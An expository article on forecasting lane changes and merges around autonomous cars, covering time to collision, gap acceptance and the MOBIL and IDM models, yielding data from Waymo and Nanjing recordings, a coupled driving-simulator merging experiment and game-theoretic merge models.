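# Predicting lane changes and merges around an autonomous car: gap acceptance, yielding and interaction-aware forecasting

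## What happens in a lane change and what must be predicted

In a lane change, a vehicle moves from one lane into the next. A merge is a lane change that a vehicle has to make because its lane or slip road is ending. In both cases the driver usually needs a gap between two other vehicles, and the driver at the back of that gap can open or close it.

An autonomous car must anticipate other vehicles moving into its lane. When it changes lane itself, it depends on what the vehicle behind the gap will do. Traffic engineers have long modelled these decisions with explicit rules, while newer models learn them from recorded traffic. In *A Survey on Data-Driven Modeling of Human Drivers' Lane-Changing Decisions*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2025) found 343 publications from the past decade that take the learned approach. They grant that rule-based models work well in constrained settings once calibrated,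 but criticize them for ignoring differences in driving style and willingness to cooperate.

### A motorway scene

*The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) describes drone recordings of 110,000 vehicles on German motorways near Cologne, where typical speeds were 80 km/h for trucks and 120 km/h for cars. Li, Li and Ni (2021), in *Exploration of lane-changing duration for heavy vehicles and passenger cars*, extracted 7,674 lane changes by cars from these recordings. Their averages give realistic figures for an example: in these lane changes, the mean speed was 29 m/s, the mean distance to the vehicle ahead was 45 m, and the mean duration was 5.7 seconds.

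Suppose a car is driving at 25 m/s (90 km/h) in the right-hand lane, 45 m behind a truck going 22 m/s (80 km/h). The car's driver wants to pass the truck. Traffic in the left-hand lane is moving at 33 m/s (about 120 km/h). One car in that lane is 30 m ahead of the driver's front bumper, and another is 40 m behind the rear bumper.

The car preparing to move left is the lane changer, and the left-hand lane is its target lane. The car 30 m ahead in the target lane is the new leader, because it will be directly in front of the lane changer after the change. The car 40 m behind is the new follower. These names come from *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The gap is the free space between the new leader and the new follower, which is 75 m here if the lane changer is 5 m long. The lag gap is the rear part of that space, the 40 m between the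 lane changer and the new follower.

The new follower is 8 m/s faster than the lane changer. If both were already in the left-hand lane and kept their speeds, they would collide after 40 ÷ 8 = 5 seconds. This is the time to collision (TTC), the distance between two vehicles divided by the speed at which that distance shrinks. An average lane change takes 5.7 seconds, so the manoeuvre does not fit into the gap unless one of them changes speed. A small change is enough. If the new follower brakes at 1.6 m/s² from the start, it matches the lane changer's speed with 20 m to spare. If the lane changer instead accelerates at 1.5 m/s², it reaches the follower's speed of 33 m/s after a little over 5 seconds, when the lag gap is about 19 m.

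TTC does not capture how close two cars are when their speeds match. In the second solution, once both cars do 33 m/s, the distance between them stops shrinking and the TTC is infinite, yet 19 m at that speed is only 0.6 seconds of travel. Krajewski and colleagues therefore list distance and time headway (how far, and how many seconds, one vehicle is behind another) alongside TTC. The simple division also ignores sideways movement. Chen and colleagues use a two-dimensional version that projects each vehicle's rectangular outline forward at constant speed and heading, and takes the time until the outlines first overlap. That time is infinite for two cars on parallel courses in separate lanes, and becomes finite only if the lane changer's heading would carry it into the other car's path. A value below 2 seconds is a common threshold for a risky encounter.

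### Motives and phases

Overtaking the truck is a discretionary lane change because the driver wants better conditions, such as a higher speed, but could stay in the lane. A lane change is mandatory when the driver must make it to follow the route. If the same car were on a slip road at 25 m/s, 200 m from the end, it would have 8 seconds before its lane ended.

The distinction between mandatory and discretionary lane changes matters for prediction because urgency may alter which gaps a driver accepts. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of Mandatory and Discretionary Lane Change Behaviors for Heavy Trucks*, compared 640 mandatory with 2,035 discretionary lane changes by truck drivers and found the mandatory ones more aggressive in both gap acceptance and execution. However, *Modeling mandatory and discretionary lane changes using dynamic interaction networks* (2022) cites a 2018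 comparison that found a significant difference in only one variable, the distance to the vehicle ahead in the original lane. Drivers with the same motive also behave differently. On German slip roads, according to *Evaluation of Connected Vehicle Identification-Aware Mixed Traffic Freeway Cooperative Merging* (2024), some drivers merge near the start of the merging lane, some observe the main road and merge midway, and others wait until the end. The critical gap, the smallest gap a given driver would accept in a given situation, is therefore hard to infer from the road layout.

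A lane change begins before the car turns, when the driver looks for a gap and judges the space ahead and behind. The driver then adjusts speed to the traffic in the target lane, which in the scene above means accelerating from 25 towards 33 m/s. The lane-change model in *LMRS*, by Schakel, Knoop and van Arem, includes this step, called synchronisation. If the gap closes, the driver looks for another. *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (2025) describes the same loop for an autonomous car on a slip road, which merges when an acceptable gap appears or waits for another.

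Then the vehicle crosses the line. The measured duration depends partly on how researchers define the start and end of the lane change. Li and colleagues defined them mainly by sideways speed and found that most vehicles finish within 3 to 8 seconds. Another group used distance from the lane centre and studied slower urban traffic. It found averages of 3.6 seconds for brisk lane changers and 4.6 seconds for gentle ones. A claim that software recognises a lane change two seconds early is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which moment counts as the start.

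During a lane change, drivers accept a shorter following distance than they would tolerate for long, then widen it gradually afterwards. Traffic engineers call this relaxation. *A formulation of the relaxation phenomenon for lane changing dynamics* (2019) explains that without relaxation, simulated vehicles have to wait for a larger gap, which is why earlier models failed to reproduce many lane changes in real data. A predictor that requires comfortable distances at every moment would also rule out merges that human drivers perform routinely.

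### The autonomous car as observer and as merging vehicle

In one role, the autonomous car observes another vehicle's lane change. Often it is the new follower, the car doing 33 m/s in the left-hand lane, and must predict whether the car behind the truck will pull out in front of it. Krajewski and colleagues extracted 850 cases from their recordings in which a vehicle cut in from the right. They treated the vehicle behind as if it were automated and measured its time headway at the moment the other vehicle entered its lane.

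In the other role, the autonomous car is the lane changer, and the new follower is typically a human driver. The car can invite that driver to cooperate but can't force them to. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, had cars doing this on freeways in five of its 13 US operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It suspended freeway rides in November 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) attributes the suspension to a series of incidents in construction zones, not to merging.

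*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar, 2025) uses 7,636 completed lane changes, at average speeds below 25 m/s, from recordings made by Waymo's vehicles in several American cities. A Waymo car was the new follower in 1,706 of them and the lane changer in 533. A clustering algorithm sorted the new followers into two classes by their acceleration and change of speed. Followers in the class labelled cooperative slowed by 5 m/s on average and braked at up to 3 m/s², while those in the other class sped up by 1.5 m/s. Human followers fell into the cooperative class in 173 of 533 cases (32%) behind a Waymo lane changer, compared with 1,376 of 5,397 (25%) behind a human one.

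All of these lane changes succeeded, so we can't conclude that two thirds of drivers refused to let the Waymo car in. Chen and colleagues define yielding as keeping or enlarging the gap so that the lane changer can use it, which a new follower with enough room can do without braking. The count excludes attempts that the new follower blocked completely. Chung and colleagues present their work as a demonstration of method because the dataset contains inaccuracies.

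### Three forecasts

Three different things are uncertain in the motorway scene, and researchers often study them separately.

- Intention prediction classifies whether a vehicle will keep its lane, move left or move right within a stated time. Will the car behind the truck pull out in the next three seconds?
- A yielding forecast concerns the new follower. Will it leave the gap usable, or close it?
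- Trajectory prediction gives positions: where each vehicle will be after one second, two seconds and so on.

Which prediction is hard depends on the autonomous car's role. When it is the new follower, it decides for itself whether to yield, but it has to predict whether the other car intends to change lanes. When it is the lane changer, it knows its own intention, and most of the risk is in predicting whether the new follower will yield. In both roles it also needs to predict trajectories, which depend on intention and yielding, because a new follower that yields will be in a different place four seconds later than one that does not.

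A merging car needs to predict whether the one driver behind it will yield, which is harder than predicting how many drivers will yield in total. Chung and colleagues fitted a model to eleven measurements taken before each lane change, including the speeds, the accelerations and the gaps ahead and behind. On lane changes not used to fit it, the model predicted a total of 633 cooperative followers, and there were 631. It was much less accurate at classifying individual events by whether the lane changer and the follower each cooperated. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect classification, was 0.48. The group notes that the classes are blurred, so some of the errors come from the labels.

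Researchers grade trajectory predictions by distance. Let e₁, e₂, …, e_T be the straight-line distances between the forecast and the true position at each of T time steps. Then

ADE = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T) ÷ T  and  FDE = e_T.

The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean position error over the whole forecast period, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the error at its end. Suppose a predictor forecasts that the new follower will hold 33 m/s, but the follower brakes at 1 m/s² to let the lane changer in. The forecast position is then off by 0.5, 2, 4.5 and 8 m after one, two, three and four seconds, so the ADE is 15 ÷ 4 = 3.75 m and the FDE is 8 m.

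Neither measure accounts for the direction of an error. A sideways error of the same 3.75 m is roughly the width of a motorway lane and would put the vehicle in the wrong lane. When a predictor produces several possible paths, researchers must also choose which error to report. If one path ends 1 m from the truth and another 9 m from it, the best FDE is 1 m and the average is 5 m. Some studies report the best. Chen and colleagues report the average over 20 paths, because the most accurate forecast cannot be identified in advance on the road.

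### From perception to plan

Software in an autonomous car usually performs four tasks in a fixed order, which *INTERACT* (2026) gives as perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception turns sensor data into a list of surrounding vehicles with their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts the paths those vehicles may take. In *Prediction-Driven Motion Planning* (2025), each forecast path comes with a confidence, a number for how likely the vehicle is to follow it. The planner then chooses the car's own path and speed. According to *ProDrive* (2026), it typically uses the forecasts to discard unsafe manoeuvres and compare the remaining candidates. Control converts the chosen path into steering, throttle and brake commands.

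Information can be lost when a forecast passes from the predictor to the planner. Suppose the autonomous car is changing lanes and its predictor gives the new follower a 60% chance of holding 33 m/s and a 40% chance of braking. A planner that uses only the likelier outcome treats it as certain that the gap is closing. *CoPlanner* (2025) reports that many systems, including some that otherwise integrate prediction with planning, reduce the forecast to a single most likely outcome when they decide. Keeping both probabilities helps only if they are calibrated, meaning that followers given a 40% chance of braking do brake in about 40 cases out of 100.

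A second problem is that prediction comes before planning, so the planner receives the forecast as a fixed input. But the new follower may hold its speed only while the autonomous car stays in its own lane, and brake once the car signals and edges left. Most existing systems still work this way, according to *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025). The alternative is conditional prediction, which forecasts what others will do if the car follows a particular plan. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, regard such "what-if" reasoning as essential in dense traffic because the car and its neighbours continuously influence one another. *INTERACT* adds that planning first and predicting afterwards still lets influence run only one way, and that letting it run both ways takes a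 great deal of computation.

### Expecting too much, expecting too little

Suppose the autonomous car predicts that the new follower will yield and enters the left-hand lane at 25 m/s, 40 m ahead of it, but the follower has not noticed or is unwilling to help. If the follower starts braking after 2 seconds, 24 m remain, and braking at 1.3 m/s² is just enough to avoid contact. After 4 seconds, only 8 m remain and it must brake at 4 m/s². The autonomous car can still avoid a collision by accelerating or turning back if its software abandons the forecast quickly enough.

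The opposite error, wrongly ruling out yielding, makes the car wait. This does little harm when the car is overtaking a truck, but on a slip road it makes the next merge harder. Suppose the car slows to 15 m/s as the end of the lane approaches. Traffic at 33 m/s now closes on it at 18 m/s, so it needs a lag gap of 90 m to get the 5 seconds that 40 m used to provide. The vehicles behind it on the slip road also have to brake. In dense traffic, the follower may yield only because the lane changer has begun to push in. *Transportation Planning and Traffic Flow Models* describes this interaction as frequent where heavy vehicles join a motorway. A car that waits for proof of yielding before it moves at all may therefore never get it.

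The observing car can make the same two errors in predicting whether another driver intends to change lanes as in predicting whether one will yield. It brakes late if it misses a cut-in, and it brakes unnecessarily if it predicts one that doesn't happen. The driver behind has no reason to expect that unnecessary braking.

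## A rule for accepting gaps: the MOBIL lane-change model

In the simplest model of a lane change, each driver has a critical gap, accepts any larger gap and rejects any smaller one. MOBIL, a rule that Kesting, Treiber and Helbing published in 2007, instead starts with how hard the new follower would have to brake if the lane changer moved in front of it. An autonomous car can use such a rule to choose its own gap or to estimate whether a neighbouring car is about to pull out.

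### Estimating critical gaps

Traffic engineers often measure a gap in seconds, as the time between two successive vehicles passing the same point. TU Delft's *Gap-acceptance theory and models*, a chapter of course notes, gives the example of a driver who rejects gaps of 3, 9, 12 and 7 seconds and then accepts one of 19. (The gaps are long because the chapter deals with overtaking into oncoming traffic.) This driver's critical gap must lie between 12 and 19 seconds. The three smaller gaps don't narrow this range, because a consistent driver who rejects 12 seconds would reject them too.

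Averaging the accepted gaps overestimates the critical gap, since drivers also accept gaps much longer than they need. In a constructed example from the same notes, critical gaps are spread evenly from 7 to 13 seconds, with a median of 10, but the median accepted gap is about 12. If traffic offered fewer long gaps, the median accepted gap would fall even if every driver's critical gap stayed the same. The 1985 edition of the American *Highway Capacity Manual* nevertheless defined the critical gap as the median accepted gap.

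The usual remedy is maximum likelihood estimation, which uses both kinds of gap. Let rᵢ be the largest gap that driver i rejected, gᵢ the gap that driver i accepted, and F(x) the share of drivers whose critical gap is below x. The probability that driver i's critical gap lies between the two is F(gᵢ) − F(rᵢ). For n drivers the likelihood is

L = [F(g₁) − F(r₁)] × [F(g₂) − F(r₂)] × … × [F(gₙ) − F(rₙ)].

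Researchers choose a shape for F, often a log-normal curve, and adjust its mean and spread to maximize L. According to TU Delft, this method passed a test on simulated drivers whose true critical gaps were known, while many respected methods failed it.

In *Critical Gap Analysis of Merging Sections at Kuala Lumpur Middle Ring Road*, Sanik, Rahimi and colleagues (2017) used a version of this approach at two merges. They estimated critical gaps of 4.5 and 4.6 seconds for cars and 5.0 seconds for heavy vehicles. These figures describe only calm traffic, because the group filmed outside peak hours and discarded every forced entry. They also discarded every accepted gap of 5 seconds or less, since drivers might have taken those by force. At one site, the midpoint between the median accepted gap and the median largest rejected gap was 6.8 seconds. A correction for traffic volume lowered this to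 4.6 seconds, shorter than any accepted gap left in the sample.

The estimated critical gap also depends on the method used. Sharma, Chakroborty and Chakraborty (2025), in *Modeling gap acceptance behavior allowing for perceptual distortions and exogenous influences*, filmed drivers turning across traffic at two Indian intersections and compared four methods. The estimates ranged from 3.7 to 4.6 seconds in Kanpur and from 2.8 to 3.6 seconds in Bikaner. A critical gap can't be checked directly, so they calculated the average waiting time that each estimate implies. Drivers in Kanpur waited 5.3 seconds on average. Two older methods implied 3.3 and 3.4 seconds, and their own method implied 4.9. Maximum likelihood has to leave out drivers who accept a smaller gap than one they have already rejected, which cut the usable data by about a quarter. The remaining drivers waited 4.1 seconds on average,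 but maximum likelihood implied 5.6.

A fixed threshold does not easily explain those inconsistent drivers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that drivers misjudge how long a gap is and that their critical gap shrinks as they wait. *Key Variables of Merging Behaviour* describes how theories of motorway merging often let the threshold vary too, for instance with the distance left in the acceleration lane. In *Merging behaviour*, Marczak, Daamen and Buisson (2013) compared two motorway sites and concluded that gap-acceptance models do not account for how likely drivers are to reject a gap.

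### How hard the follower must brake

A threshold in seconds also leaves out how fast the new follower is catching up. For Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, that rules out gap-acceptance models based only on the vehicle's speed. MOBIL takes account of the speed difference through a car-following model, a formula for how a driver accelerates or brakes behind another vehicle. Its usual partner is the intelligent driver model (IDM):

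acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + vT + vΔv ÷ (2√(ab))

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the desired speed, s the distance to the vehicle ahead and Δv the speed at which the driver is closing on it. The driver's maximum acceleration is a, and b is a comfortable braking rate. The gap the driver wants, s*, consists of a minimum gap s₀, the distance covered in the desired time gap T, and an allowance for the closing speed. On an empty road s is very large, so the last term in the brackets vanishes and the driver accelerates towards v₀. As s shrinks, that term grows with the square of s*/s and the driver brakes.

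MOBIL's safety criterion applies this formula to the new follower as if the lane change had already happened. If ãₙ is the resulting acceleration, the lane changer may go only if

ãₙ ≥ −b_safe,

where b_safe is a limit on braking of about 4 m/s². UN rules on automated lane changes also restrict how hard the follower may have to brake. Putting the IDM into the criterion and solving for the distance gives the lag gap that the lane changer needs:

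s ≥ s* ÷ √(1 + b_safe/a − (v/v₀)⁴).

This works as a critical gap that changes with the speeds of both cars. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008) lists values for a "normal" driver: a desired speed of 33.3 m/s, a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a minimum gap of 2 m, an acceleration of 1.4 m/s² and comfortable braking of 2 m/s². Suppose such a driver is the new follower at 30 m/s and the lane changer is travelling at 25 m/s. Then 2√(ab) is 3.35 m/s², and the desired gap is 2 + 45 + 30 × 5 ÷ 3.35 = 91.8 m. The square root is √(1 + 2.857 − 0.659) = 1.79, so the lane changer needs 91.8 ÷ 1.79 = 51 m. If both cars are travelling at 25 m/s, the desired gap is 39.5 m, the root is 1.88 and the lane changer needs 21 m.

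| New follower | Lane changer | Desired gap s* | Lag gap needed | Lag gap in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 25 m/s | 92 m | 51 m | 1.7 |
| 25 m/s | 25 m/s | 40 m | 21 m | 0.8 |
| 33 m/s | 25 m/s | 130 m | 77 m | 2.3 |
| 33 m/s | 33 m/s | 52 m | 30 m | 0.9 |

At equal speeds, the criterion permits a lane change even when the time gap to the follower is little more than half what the follower desires. It therefore allows the short distances that drivers tolerate just after a lane change.

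The last two rows apply to the car stuck behind the truck. It had a lag gap of 40 m and would need 77 m. If it accelerated to 33 m/s first, it would have about 19 m and need 30 m. Both attempts fail the criterion, although the follower could have made the first one work by braking gently. At 40 m, the IDM gives a braking rate of 14.8 m/s², well above the roughly 9 m/s² a car can manage. Treiber and Kesting list this overreaction to a vehicle that cuts in and leaves a very small gap as one of the model's imperfections. An autonomous car that chose its gaps with the unmodified formula would reject many that human drivers use.

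### Gain and politeness

A safe lane change may still be pointless. For discretionary lane changes MOBIL therefore adds an incentive criterion:

(ã_c − a_c) + p × [(ãₙ − aₙ) + (ã_o − a_o)] > Δa.

The letters c, n and o stand for the lane changer, the new follower and the old follower, which is the vehicle behind the lane changer in its original lane. Each bracket contains one vehicle's acceleration after the change minus its acceleration before. The politeness factor p sets how much weight the lane changer gives to the other two vehicles' changes in acceleration, and the threshold Δa prevents lane changes for a trivial gain.

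Suppose the car is again doing 25 m/s, 45 m behind the truck at 22 m/s, but traffic in the left-hand lane is moving at 30 m/s. The new leader is 60 m ahead, the new follower is 60 m behind, and nobody is following in the right-hand lane. With the "normal" values, the car has to brake at 1.7 m/s² behind the truck but could accelerate at 0.95 m/s² in the left-hand lane, a gain of 2.65 m/s². The new follower would go from accelerating at 0.3 m/s² to braking at 2.8 m/s², a loss of 3.1 m/s², and that braking is within the safety limit. If p is 0.2, the total is about 2.0 m/s² and the car changes lane. If p is 1, the total is −0.4 m/s² and the car stays behind the truck.

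Treiber and Kesting note that most other lane-change models amount to setting p at zero. Simulations with MOBIL typically use values up to 0.5. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* points out that because the formula includes the old follower, a "pushy" driver can induce a slower driver ahead to move over. A high value of p may be worthwhile for automated cars. *Non-local Evasive Overtaking of Downstream Incidents in Distributed Behavior Planning* (2022) cites two studies in which very polite automated cars improved safety and traffic flow on roads shared with human drivers.

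A merging driver has to leave the lane, so whether to go now depends on the safety criterion. The politeness parameter doesn't help predict whether the merge will succeed, because it describes how much the lane changer considers the new follower. MOBIL has no parameter for how willing the new follower is to make room for the lane changer.

### A follower that always obeys the formula

The safety criterion assumes that the follower will yield. The lane changer calculates ãₙ and relies on the follower to brake at that rate. MOBIL does not estimate the probability that the follower is looking elsewhere, brakes late or speeds up to close the gap. Kesting and colleagues write that the criterion prevents crashes caused by lane changes as long as the car-following model is itself crash-free. This guarantee holds in simulation because every simulated follower obeys that model.

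On a real road, the lane changer doesn't know the follower's parameters either. For an "aggressive" driver, Kesting and colleagues suggest a time gap of 1 second and comfortable braking of 3 m/s², with a higher desired speed and acceleration. With those values, the lag gap needed in front of a follower at 30 m/s drops from 51 m to 38 m. An autonomous car with 40 m available would therefore change lanes in front of a driver it judged aggressive, but not in front of one it judged normal. This is hard to accept as a forecast of yielding, because the parameters describe how closely a driver likes to follow, and a driver who likes to follow closely may well be the least willing to let anyone in.

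The harm from this assumption depends on what the follower does instead. A follower 51 m back that holds 30 m/s takes 10 seconds to reach a lane changer travelling at 25 m/s, which leaves time to correct the mistake. A follower that starts 21 m back at equal speed and accelerates at 1 m/s² to close the gap arrives in 6.5 seconds. In the same position, MOBIL's follower would brake at 4 m/s².

*Vehicle path and traffic flow optimization via lane changing* (2023) compares the trade-off between a driver's own advantage and other drivers' disadvantage to classical game theory. The comparison is loose, because only the lane changer makes a choice in MOBIL, while game models of merging let the follower choose too.

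### Forced and cooperative merging

Drivers in dense traffic often merge when no gap is large enough. In a forced merge, the lane changer pushes in and the new follower has to slow down. In a cooperative merge, the new follower makes room beforehand. Lee (2006), in *Modeling Gap Acceptance at Freeway Merges*, fitted a single critical-gap function to normal, forced and cooperative merges, using vehicle trajectories from congested freeways. *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* (2020) reports that drivers begin to merge even when their chosen gap is below the critical value. An autonomous car that relied on a critical gap to predict cut-ins would miss these merges.

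MOBIL leaves out cooperation by drivers in the target lane by design. Kesting and colleagues divide a lane change into a strategic stage (which lane the route requires), a tactical stage (preparing the change) and an operational stage (deciding whether to go now). They place cooperation in the tactical stage, and MOBIL covers only the operational one. Until the lane changer has moved over, an IDM follower responds only to the vehicle directly ahead of it.

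Chen, Knoop and colleagues (2023), of Southeast University in Nanjing and Delft University of Technology, measured what real followers do in that interval. For *How Gaps are Created during Anticipation of Lane Changes*, they filmed three merging areas in Nanjing by drone during the morning peak, when average speeds were between 5 and 12 m/s. They call the interval anticipation. It starts with the lane changer's first clear sideways movement and ends when the vehicle reaches the edge of the target lane. For each of 3,840 lane changes, they compared the follower's spacing at the start and end of the interval with what a simple car-following model would predict.

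In 2,612 cases (68%), the follower dropped back relative to that prediction, and the gap between the new leader and new follower grew by an average of 5.4 m. In the other 32%, the gap shrank by an average of 4.7 m. Followers who made room hardly braked. Their speed fell by only 0.2 m/s on average while the new leader's rose by 0.6 m/s, so the gap grew mostly because they did not match the leader's acceleration. A shrinking gap does not prove that the follower refused to make room, because those followers had started with unusually long spacing and the vehicle ahead of them was slowing down.

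At such speeds, a few metres can determine whether a lane changer accepts a gap. An IDM follower with the "normal" values, driving at a steady 8 m/s, keeps 14 m behind its leader. A lane changer at the same speed needs 5 m for its own length and 7.1 m behind it to satisfy the safety criterion, which leaves less than 2 m in front. If it applies the same braking limit to itself, it also needs 7.1 m in front, or 19.3 m in all. The cooperative followers in Nanjing provided an extra 5.4 m, which would widen the 14 m gap to 19.4 m. A rule that doesn't account for this anticipation would reject the 14 m gap even though the follower is about to make it wide enough.

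Chen, Knoop and colleagues also tried to predict which followers would make room. Using only the follower's speed and spacing relative to the new leader, their statistical model classified 71% of cases correctly, barely better than always guessing that the gap would grow. Adding the lane changer's speed and its distance ahead of the follower, among other measurements, raised this to 94%. Followers were more likely to make room when the lane changer was slow and close in front of them. The model was nearly as accurate on recordings made at other sites and at night. So followers respond to the lane changer before it enters their lane, a response the IDM does not represent.

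Like the Waymo recordings, the sample contains only successful lane changes, all in congested traffic. The group also set aside 231 cases in which the follower overtook the lane changer before it moved in. Those followers did not yield by the definition used here.

### Where such models are still used

MOBIL needs few parameters and little computation, and researchers use it both to predict other cars' lane changes and to check the autonomous car's own. *Driving Intention Recognition and Lane Change Prediction on the Highway* (2019) calculates the MOBIL incentives for moving left and moving right, with the politeness factor p set to 0.35, and feeds both into a predictor. *Automated Lane Change Decision Making using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses MOBIL and the IDM to judge whether the car's decision is safe.

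Traffic simulations also use rule-based drivers. Vissim, a commercial simulator, adds cooperation, so a follower brakes to let another vehicle in unless this would require braking harder than a set limit. According to PTV Group's *Editing the driving behavior parameter Lane change behavior*, the default limit is 3 m/s², and the follower uses at most half of its desired braking until the other vehicle starts to move across. Vissim also has a rule-based lane-change model for simulated autonomous vehicles, but according to PTV Group's *How the Automatic Lane Change (ALC) Decision Model works*, it does not cover mandatory changes such as merges.

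A planner tested among IDM drivers is likely to look better at merging than it is. Once the autonomous car has moved into the target lane, the simulated follower always brakes for it, however small the gap. A planner that has learned to push in will therefore succeed repeatedly, and the test will never include a driver who sees the car and keeps accelerating.

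## Who goes first: merging experiments in a linked driving simulator

In MOBIL, only the lane changer makes a decision, and a formula determines the follower's response. In a real merge, the two drivers watch and influence each other. Road recordings give limited insight into how they settle who goes first, because researchers can't replay an encounter with one car starting two metres further back. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *Human Merging Behavior in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, therefore had two people drive towards the same merge point in one simulation. No autonomous car took part, but the results apply to one on either the slip road or the main road, because in both positions it must predict whether a human driver will go ahead of it or drop back.

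### Two drivers and one merge point

Nine pairs of volunteers, with a mean age of 25, took part at Delft University of Technology. Each pair sat in the same room, separated by a curtain, and wore noise-cancelling headphones that played music. Each volunteer saw both cars from above on a screen and controlled one with the pedals of a gaming steering wheel. The cars followed their roads automatically, so the volunteers did not need to steer.

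The track had three sections of 50 m. The first was a tunnel, where both cars ran at constant speed and the drivers could only watch. They gained control once both cars had left the tunnel, about 4.9 seconds before the merge point. Beyond that point, one car followed the other on a single road. The researchers told participants to "maintain their initial velocity yet prevent a collision" and said that neither car had right of way. A collision paused the experiment for 20 seconds, longer than a whole trial.

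Either both cars started at 10 m/s, or one started at 9.6 m/s and the other at 10.4 m/s. The group also varied the projected headway (0, 2 or 4 m), which is how far one front bumper would be ahead of the other at the merge point if both drivers held their speed. The cars were 4.5 m long, so they would always have collided if neither driver had reacted. Each pair drove each of 11 combinations of headway and speed ten times, which gave a total of 990 trials.

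The group recorded who reached the merge point first and how both drivers changed speed. It also measured the conflict resolution time, which runs from the moment the drivers gain control until their current speeds would no longer lead to a collision.

### Why the faster driver usually went second

The drivers collided in 28 trials. In the other 962, the starting positions and speeds largely determined who went first. When neither driver had an advantage, each side went first in about half of the trials. In five of the ten unequal conditions, the same side went first every time, whichever pair was driving. In a sixth, the same side went first in all but one trial, and in the remaining four, one side went first in a large majority of trials.

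Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, an earlier version of the study, give the coefficients of a statistical model fitted to these outcomes. If we leave out the small differences between pairs and between sides, the probability P that a driver merges first follows

ln(P ÷ (1 − P)) = 1.15h − 3.41Δv.

Here h is the driver's projected headway advantage in metres, and Δv is the driver's speed minus the other driver's in m/s. At equal speeds, a driver with a 2 m headway advantage has a 91% chance of going first. When neither driver has a projected headway advantage, one who is 0.8 m/s faster has only a 6% chance of going first.

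When two cars are due at the merge point at the same moment, the faster driver usually merges second because that car is further away when the drivers gain control. At 10.4 m/s, a car covers the 50 m approach in 4.8 seconds, while a car at 9.6 m/s covers only 46 m in that time. The faster car therefore leaves the tunnel almost 4 m behind the other.

If the cars are level at the tunnel exit instead, the faster driver has the better chance. A driver who is 0.8 m/s faster will be about 4 m ahead at the merge point, and the formula gives that driver an 87% chance of going first. So being slower does not in itself give a driver priority. An existing lead counts for more than one that will develop only if both cars hold their speed. A predictor that compares only arrival times would miss this, because it would treat any two cars due at the same moment as evenly matched.

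Drivers took longest to resolve the conflict when neither had an advantage. According to a second fitted model, they needed 1.6 seconds if the driver who went first had no advantage and 0.6 seconds if that driver had 4 m of projected headway at equal speed. Many drivers accelerated or braked as soon as they gained control, and in most trials one sped up while the other slowed down. They then held a roughly constant acceleration until something prompted a new decision, so a plot of their speed over time shows straight lines with sharp corners.

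The starting conditions had much less influence on the gap drivers left. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers’ behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) reports an average gap of 4.5 m at the merge point, or 0.45 seconds of travel at 10 m/s. That is about half the gap MOBIL's safety criterion would require of a "normal" follower at this speed. In one pair, the gap varied between 0 and 9 m under identical starting conditions.

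These findings also make it harder to judge a driver's character from a merge. *On Social Interactions of Merging Behaviors at Highway On-Ramps in Congested Traffic* labels main-road drivers "rude" if they overtake a merging car and "courteous" if they let it in. Siebinga and colleagues advise caution with such labels because the outcome depends so strongly on the cars' positions and speeds. A planner that infers a driver's cooperativeness from one encounter could likewise mistake the effects of position and speed for character.

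### Merging as a game

Game theory can model both drivers' choices together. *A merging-giveway interaction model of cars in a merging section* (Kita, 1999) assumes that each driver forecasts the other's action and chooses the best response. In that model, the main-road driver gives way by moving to the adjacent lane. In later models, the driver can also give way by slowing down.

The payoffs below are invented, but they are arranged as in *Game Theoretic Model for Lane Changing* (Arbis and Dixit, 2019). Each cell lists the lane changer's payoff first. The lane changer loses 2 by waiting, the follower loses 1 by giving way, and each loses 10 in a conflict.

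| | Follower gives way | Follower does not give way |
|---|---|---|
| Lane changer merges | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Lane changer waits | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither driver could do better by changing only their own. This game has two in which neither driver chooses at random. Either the lane changer merges and the follower gives way, or the lane changer waits and the follower carries on. The payoffs alone don't determine which will happen.

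Another possibility is a mixed strategy, in which each driver chooses at random with fixed probabilities, as in Kita's *Game theoretical analysis of interaction between merging and through cars at on-ramps*. With the payoffs above, the lane changer would merge 10% of the time and the follower would give way 80% of the time, so both would hold back in 72% of encounters. Other payoffs would change these percentages, but drivers who randomize independently would still sometimes choose incompatible actions. The Delft drivers mostly made compatible opening moves. A game model could explain this if both drivers use the visible positions and speeds to settle on the same equilibrium, but the payoff table does not describe how they do so.

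Siebinga and colleagues compared the assumptions of game models with their results rather than fitting Kita's payoffs to the trials. They found that the initial positions and speeds strongly affect who goes first, as Kita's model assumes. Differences in personal preference, which a game can represent as different payoffs, mattered only when the drivers were closely matched. The results count more heavily against models in which drivers continuously optimize their acceleration, because the participants changed theirs only at a few moments.

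Arbis and Dixit's game model allows for imperfect judgement. It uses a quantal response equilibrium, in which drivers' beliefs about each other are correct on average but subject to error, and drivers choose the better action more often than the worse one. Arbis and Dixit fitted the model to 397 encounters on Interstate 80 in California. It still treats the merge as a single choice that both drivers make at the same time. It also counts a main-road driver as giving way only if they brake at 0.25 m/s² or more. That definition would miss many of the followers in Nanjing, who made room by not keeping up with the car ahead.

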